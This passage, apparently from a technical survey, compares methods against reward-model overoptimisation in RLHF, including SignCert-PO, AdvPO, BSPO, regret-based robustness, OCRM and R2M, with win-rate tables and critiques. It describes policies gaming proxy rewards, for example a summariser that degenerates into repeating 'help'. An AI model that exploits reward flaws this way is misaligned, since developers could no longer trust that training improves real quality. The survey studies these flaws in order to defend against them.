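| 2 | (1.5, 3.6) | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | (−0.3, −3.4) | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 4 | (−2.4, −0.7) | −2.4 | 0.96 | −1.65 |

Response 2 has the highest score, but its value for the second feature is unusually large. The reward head gives that feature zero weight. If the correct weight were slightly negative, most of response 2's advantage would disappear. SignCert-PO therefore reinforces response 1 more strongly than response 2.

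Response 3 has a radius smaller than $\varepsilon$, so its weight is negative and its update changes direction. Training makes the response more likely, although the reward model scored it below average. Ono and colleagues describe unreliable responses as "effectively removed", but their pseudocode doesn't stop the weight from falling below zero. It sets $\varepsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of the responses has a radius below $\varepsilon$. The best share for Pythia-1B was 0.4, so two in five responses had their updates reversed.

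### One worst case for all responses

AdvPO also guards against errors in the last layer, but it assumes a single worst-case weight vector for all the policy's responses. Ono and colleagues show why this can fail to separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. In the basic version, without reference responses, the worst weight vector within a distance $\varepsilon$ lowers the policy's average reward by

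$$\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)]\big\|.$$

This penalty depends on the average hidden state and doesn't account for how fragile each response's score is. In the example, suppose the average hidden state points in the same direction as $w$. The worst weight vector is then (0.7, 0), which shrinks all four advantages by 30%. Response 2 still has the largest advantage, so training still reinforces it most.

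Applying the worst case to the sum of the advantages wouldn't help either. The advantages in a group add up to zero for any weight vector, so the worst possible sum is zero.

Ono and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight possible actions, two of which the proxy overrates because of features that the true reward slightly penalises. Under ordinary training, the policy ended up choosing those two. Using a shared worst case helped only somewhat, even with the best of 20 penalty strengths, and SignCert-PO earned the highest true reward. The researchers had given the two overrated actions the unusual features that SignCert-PO detects, so the example shows how the method works but gives little evidence of how often it would apply.

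Taking a separate worst case for each response lets the reward head be wrong in a different way each time, while a real reward head has only one set of errors. The method is therefore more pessimistic than a shared worst case over the same advantages, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge. It also treats every direction of error as equally likely. AdvPO uses the training responses to estimate which weights are uncertain. Ono and colleagues show that their radius could do the same if the developer had the reward model's training data.

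### Testing SignCert-PO

The radius accounts only for errors in the last layer, but it also predicted the effect of other changes. Ono and colleagues added random noise to the whole reward model and counted how often each advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the radius, and 0.67 when they added noise to the input embeddings instead. Responses with a larger radius also agreed more often with the gold model. Still, the radius can only overstate robustness to small changes in the whole network, because it leaves out changes to the earlier layers.

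The researchers used SignCert-PO together with a KL penalty. With Pythia-1B on the summaries, they also tried a range of KL weights for ordinary GRPO. Larger weights kept the policy closer to the reference model, but no weight brought the gold reward as high as SignCert-PO did. With a weight of 0.01 for both methods, GRPO ended with a win rate of 21.0% and SignCert-PO with 60.0%. GRPO had reached 55.8% before it declined, so perfectly timed early stopping would have recovered most of the difference. But timing it that well requires a reliable measure of true quality during training, which SignCert-PO does not need. Both methods took about 7.5 seconds per step.

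Most of the gain came from the size of the advantages. When the researchers ignored the hidden states and subtracted the same amount from the size of every advantage, the win rate was 54.3%. In SignCert-PO, the responses with the lowest weights were mainly those that scored close to the group's average, and their distance in feature space was similar to that of the other responses. This differs from the original idea of catching high-scoring outliers. A badly overrated response has a large advantage, so it often has a large radius too, and SignCert-PO keeps most of its weight.

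Ono and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs used to train the reward model. The table gives the win rate on the summaries, using the best of six settings for SignCert-PO.

| Preference pairs | Pythia 1B, GRPO | Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| 580,000 | 63.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
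| 1.2 million | 55.3% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

They conclude that the method helps most when preference data are scarce and does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. The Pythia results fit the first claim only loosely, since the gain shrinks from 39 points to 5 as the data increase, then rises to 23 and finally becomes a loss of 8. With 2.3 million pairs, all six settings of SignCert-PO did worse than GRPO. The researchers say that the reward model overfits with that much data, but a safeguard against its errors ought to help in that case. For Qwen, the differences are all under two points, which is within the sampling error of the 512 test prompts. Only the results for the fewest pairs are averaged over several runs, so the swings in the Pythia results may be partly due to chance.

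## How the methods compare, and what too much caution costs

Researchers usually test a new safeguard on their own choice of models and data, so the gains they report are hard to compare. Ono and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons by training policies with SignCert-PO and three other safeguards on the same two tasks. The others were an ensemble that lowers a response's score when its members disagree; BSPO, which gives unsupported tokens the lowest value; and AdvPO, which assumes one worst-case last layer for all responses.

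### Six policies on two tasks

The tasks were the TL;DR summaries and AlpacaFarm's general instructions. The table shows how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer at the end of training, according to a gold model. Figures marked with an asterisk come from a single run, and the others are averages over three runs.

| Training | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
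|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| GRPO, no added method | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1%* | 81.8%* | 38.3%* | 46.9%* |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0%* | 63.1%* | 31.3%* | 43.8%* |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1%* | 90.0%* | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

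SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns. It leads the next best policy by at least 10 points in two of them, Pythia 1B on the summaries and Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. The other three leads are only 1.2 to 2.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

The ranking of the competing methods depends heavily on the policy model. BSPO did best with Qwen 1.5B on the summaries, but with Qwen 3B it finished 27 points below ordinary GRPO. AdvPO came second with Pythia 1B and last among the trained policies with Qwen 1.5B on the same task. Some of these changes may come from the gold model used as judge, which was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones.

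The ensemble's 6.1% is worse than the result without reinforcement learning. Its three reward models had only 410 million parameters each, to keep the total size comparable, but three models of 1 billion parameters each did no better (5.9%). In one published example, the ensemble's policy summarised a request for dating advice mostly by repeating the word "help". The penalty applies when the reward models disagree, so all three probably overrated such text. Coste and colleagues had better results with a similar penalty and five reward models.

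On AlpacaFarm, ordinary GRPO left both policies worse than they were before training. SignCert-PO prevented this, but it improved Qwen 3B by only 2.9 points over the starting model, so skipping reinforcement learning would have given nearly the same result.

Ono and colleagues were testing their own method, SignCert-PO, against versions of BSPO and AdvPO that they wrote themselves because they found no public code. They chose each method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. This is itself a best-of-N selection, and it favoured SignCert-PO because they tried six settings for it, four for AdvPO and three for BSPO. With Pythia 1B, the six SignCert-PO settings gave win rates from 20.3% to 60.0%, and three of them were below AdvPO's 47.0%. A developer without a gold model could not pick the best setting this way.

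### What a gold-reward test can show

In these tests, the gold model both labels the proxy's training data and judges the final policy, so a high win rate means the policy has learned the gold model's preferences, including its faults. If the gold model scores confident answers too highly, the proxy learns to do the same, and a policy that exploits this error appears to improve. The risk is probably greater when the two models are closely related. In *PIRA*, for example, the proxy and the gold model were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The gold model's labels are also less noisy than human labels, because people often disagree about close pairs.

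As a check, Ono and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B, a language model unrelated to the policies, proxies and gold models, judge their Pythia 1B summaries. SignCert-PO's win rate fell from 60.0% to 43.7% and AdvPO's from 47.0% to 25.1%, but the five trained policies stayed in the same order. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on a quirk of one gold model, at least for Pythia 1B.

The gap between methods also depends on when it is measured. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO finished 39 points ahead of GRPO, but its best checkpoint was only 6 points ahead of GRPO's (62.1% against 55.8%). DPO peaked at 52.3% and finished at 49.2%, which was higher than the final results of the ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO.

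A weak baseline can also make a safeguard look better. On the same summaries, with the same policy size and gold model, Ackermann and colleagues got 62.9% from ordinary PPO, slightly more than SignCert-PO's 60.0%. They used more than twice as many preference pairs, so this doesn't show that PPO is the better method. But SignCert-PO's 39-point gain over its 21.0% baseline might be much smaller over a stronger one.

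All of these policies are small. The largest in the SignCert-PO experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and at that size SignCert-PO beat GRPO by only 1.7 points in a single run (89.0% against 87.3%). The safeguards might help either more or less with the much larger models that companies deploy.

The experiments also don't show whether companies use any of these methods. Ackermann and colleagues mention that Meta has disclosed training Llama 3 in several rounds of sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Repeated rounds keep the preference data close to what the current policy writes, which addresses the same problem without making the reward model smoother or more conservative.

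### When more caution lowers quality

The downside of caution is easy to see in SignCert-PO because one setting, the share of responses it treats as too fragile, controls how cautious the method is. The table shows how this setting affected the proxy's accuracy and the final win rate on the summaries. Accuracy is the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses, averaged over training.

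| Share of fragile responses | Pythia 1B, proxy accuracy | Pythia 1B, win rate | Qwen 1.5B, proxy accuracy | Qwen 1.5B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.9% | 21.0% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.3% | 30.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 62.1% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.7% | 53.6% |

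Under ordinary training, the Pythia proxy was barely better than chance on the policy's responses, and more caution helped until the share reached 0.4. The Qwen proxy started out more reliable, and each increase in caution made it more accurate but lowered the policy's win rate. A reward model can stay accurate because the policy writes responses that are easy to judge, even if they are no better. The best setting for Pythia would have lowered the Qwen policy's win rate by almost 7 points compared with no safeguard.

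The gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and GRPO when the KL weight was too low, at 0.001, a tenth of the usual value for Pythia 1B. But combining safeguards can make training too cautious, as seemed to happen when Xu and colleagues used PET with a KL penalty.

### Worst-case regret in place of worst-case value

A common form of caution is to judge a policy by the lowest reward it could earn if the scores were wrong. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is too pessimistic. They instead judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the most it could fall short of the best policy under the same altered scores.

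Suppose response A scores 1, response B scores 0, and an adversary may change the two scores by a total of 2 points.

| How often the policy writes A | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 1.50 |

The adversary minimises the policy's value by taking 2 points from whichever response the policy writes more often. An even split limits this loss, so it has the best worst-case value. But its regret is large if the adversary instead adds 2 points to A, because the best policy then earns 3 and the even split only 1.5. A policy that always writes A does badly if B gains 2 points, because B is then the better response. Writing A 75% of the time gives the lowest worst-case regret.

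In general, let $r_i$ be the score of response $i$, $\pi_i$ its probability and $\delta$ the adversary's budget. The value rule chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta\max_i \pi_i,$$

while the regret rule maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i).$$

The value rule's penalty depends only on the largest probability, whichever response has it. In the example, the policy therefore jumps from always writing A to an even split once $\delta$ exceeds the one-point gap between the scores. Under the regret rule, A's probability declines gradually, as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2\delta}$. With a budget of $\delta = 1.01$, the value rule gives A a probability of 50% and the regret rule 99.5%.

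Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy. This advantage is limited, because when the ranking is correct, always writing the top-scoring response does at least as well as either policy. If B is really the better response in the example, the even split does better than the regret policy.

A language model can't list every possible response, so Wang and colleagues turn the regret rule into a bonus on sampled responses. In a smoothed version of the rule, GRPO optimises

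$$r_i + \delta\,\frac{e^{(r_i - \delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(r_j - \delta\pi_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the bonus concentrates on a few responses. The practical version computes the bonus within each sampled group, after rescaling the group's probabilities to add up to one. The budget grows as the policy moves away from the initial model.

The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely writes, so it spreads probability over several promising answers. It doesn't depend on how well the preference data support a response, so an overrated response can also get a large bonus. BSPO or an uncertainty penalty might have lowered that response's value instead.

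### A second comparison of safeguards

Wang and colleagues tested the regret rule and several other safeguards on a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy and the gold model were both versions of DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. They agreed on 85.7% of pairs. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, averaged over five runs, and the proxy reward at the same point. Both are measured as improvements over the initial policy.

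| Training | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, smoothed bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |

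All the older safeguards peaked below ordinary GRPO, but comparing peaks doesn't capture the benefit of a method that mainly delays the decline. BSPO and InfoRM peaked at larger KL divergences than GRPO did (about 42 and 45, compared with 39), so they may have delayed overoptimisation while also lowering the best achievable quality. Ono and colleagues measured results at the end of training, where delaying the decline matters much more.

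The regret rule beat the value rule in both versions, which supports the argument that worst-case value is too cautious. The comparison with GRPO is less decisive. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, peaked below GRPO, so the 0.16 gain depends on the smoothing and the growing budget. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model, which a developer may not have, to calibrate the starting budget and tune other settings.

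### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the stronger claim that caution early in training can increase reward hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\lambda$, the weight that ties the policy to its reference model. They then trained each policy on school-level maths problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. Their measure of hacking rose from 31.1 at the lowest $\lambda$ to 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest.

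This experiment constrained the policy and used the same ordinary reward model ensemble for all three runs, so it can't show that a smooth or conservative reward model would make hacking worse. A higher $\lambda$ also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the DPO policy during the later reinforcement learning. The runs differed at both stages, so the earlier stage may not explain the difference in their results.

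The measure of hacking is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the share of correct answers by their starting values, subtract the second result from the first, and add up only the positive differences. The difference was negative for most of training. By their definition, this means that accuracy had risen more than the proxy reward, relative to where each started, but they interpret it as the proxy overestimating true performance. In the run with the lowest $\lambda$, the difference fell as low as −3 million, most likely because the model gave no correct answers in the first test, so later accuracy was divided by almost zero.

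Their explanation for the effect is that a high $\lambda$ makes the policy's responses less varied and less like the reward models' training data. But the variety of word choices, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three policies (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the training data. The paper's proposition that entropy falls as $\lambda$ rises also contradicts the proof in its appendix, which concludes that entropy rises.

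The paper treats the perfect rank order of its three results as statistically significant, but three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The curve that Sahoo and colleagues use to recommend a safe $\lambda$ has three free parameters and passes through three points, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it is right. The paradox may be real, but this experiment provides little support for it.

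### Reweighting old comparisons

Caution limits what the policy can gain from responses the reward model can't score accurately. Off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), from Ackermann and colleagues, instead makes the reward model more accurate on the responses the policy now produces. It does this without new labels, by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's.

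The exact weight of a pair is the ratio between its probability under the current policy $\pi$ and under the supervised model that wrote it:

$$q = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

With unlimited data, a reward model trained with these weights would fit the current policy's responses as well as the network allows. With limited data, a few pairs would dominate. If every token in two 50-token summaries became twice as likely, $q$ would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and that pair would outweigh the rest of the dataset. The researchers therefore flatten the weights to

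$$w = \left(\frac{q}{0.9 + 0.1\,q}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The pair in the example now has a weight of 1.002. If every token had become half as likely instead, the pair's weight would be 0.93. The flattened weights therefore hardly change the training loss.

The method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy on 100,000 sampled responses. At the start of each policy stage, it makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and resets PPO's value function. The table shows win rates after three stages, according to a gold model. Only the first row is an average over several runs.

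| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM did best in every row. It also raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge. The two rounds of retraining increased the total running time by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes.

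Most of the full method's gain over PPO may come from moving the KL reference rather than from reweighting. In single runs with Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues later found that such reference resets work well on their own. The remaining 4 points could come from the weights, from chance, or from switching to a freshly trained reward model whose errors the policy had not yet learned to exploit. Testing a retrained reward model with equal weights would help separate these explanations, but the published ablations don't include that test.

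Even exact weights cannot help with a kind of response the supervised model never wrote, because the data contains no comparisons covering it to reweight. The method also requires the probability of each training response under the model that wrote it, which a developer using someone else's preference data may not have.

OCRM can be combined with SignCert-PO, a safeguard that acts during policy training. Ono and colleagues found that with Pythia 1B, OCRM raised GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6% and SignCert-PO's from 60.0% to 62.3%. OCRM and SignCert-PO seem to prevent much of the same damage, since together they did little better than SignCert-PO alone. Each result with OCRM comes from one run.

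### Updating the reward model at every step

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy step and gives it access to the policy's hidden states. They found that these states tend to be more alike for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels.

An attention layer combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response, and the scoring layer turns the result into a reward. At first the score depends mainly on the reward model's representation, and the policy's states gain influence as training continues. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the winner and loser of a new comparison. It trains only the attention and scoring layers on these pairs,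 so the updates take little compute.

The training loss also includes a term meant to widen the gaps between scores when a group of responses gets nearly equal ones. For a group of $K$ responses, this term is the entropy

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\log p_j, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\right).$$

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, doubling every gap between scores leaves the entropy unchanged. The entropy falls when one response stands out from the others. The term therefore pushes the reward model to separate its top-scoring response from the rest, which is almost the opposite of conservatism.

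The table compares R2M with ordinary GRPO and three simpler variants. The first two columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last shows win rates on Reddit summaries.

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.5% | 22.7% | 75.2% |
| Reward model with extra training beforehand | 31.5% | 22.9% | 66.3% |
| Updates to the scoring layer only | 32.0% | 23.5% | 67.0% |
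| R2M without updates | 25.6% | 17.4% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 25.8% | 81.0% |

R2M improved on GRPO by 3 to 6 points. Both the hidden states and the updates seem necessary. Updating only the scoring layer helped on AlpacaEval but lowered the win rate on summaries by 8 points. In a separate test with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced Llama's win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, which is lower than the 28.4% it reached with RLOO alone.

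The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. This is surprising, because the new labels come only from the reward model's own scores. The policy's hidden states may supply useful information that the reward model lacked. But if the reward model gives its highest score to a response that exploits a flaw, R2M labels that response as the winner and strengthens the error.

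Huang and colleagues report that R2M policies moved farther from the reference model than ordinary ones and still gave better answers, which they present as evidence that R2M resists overoptimisation. The evidence would be stronger if they had tracked a gold reward during training, since final win rates can't show whether quality had already begun to fall. Some of the researchers work at ByteDance, but they tested R2M on publicly available models, so the results don't show whether the company uses it.
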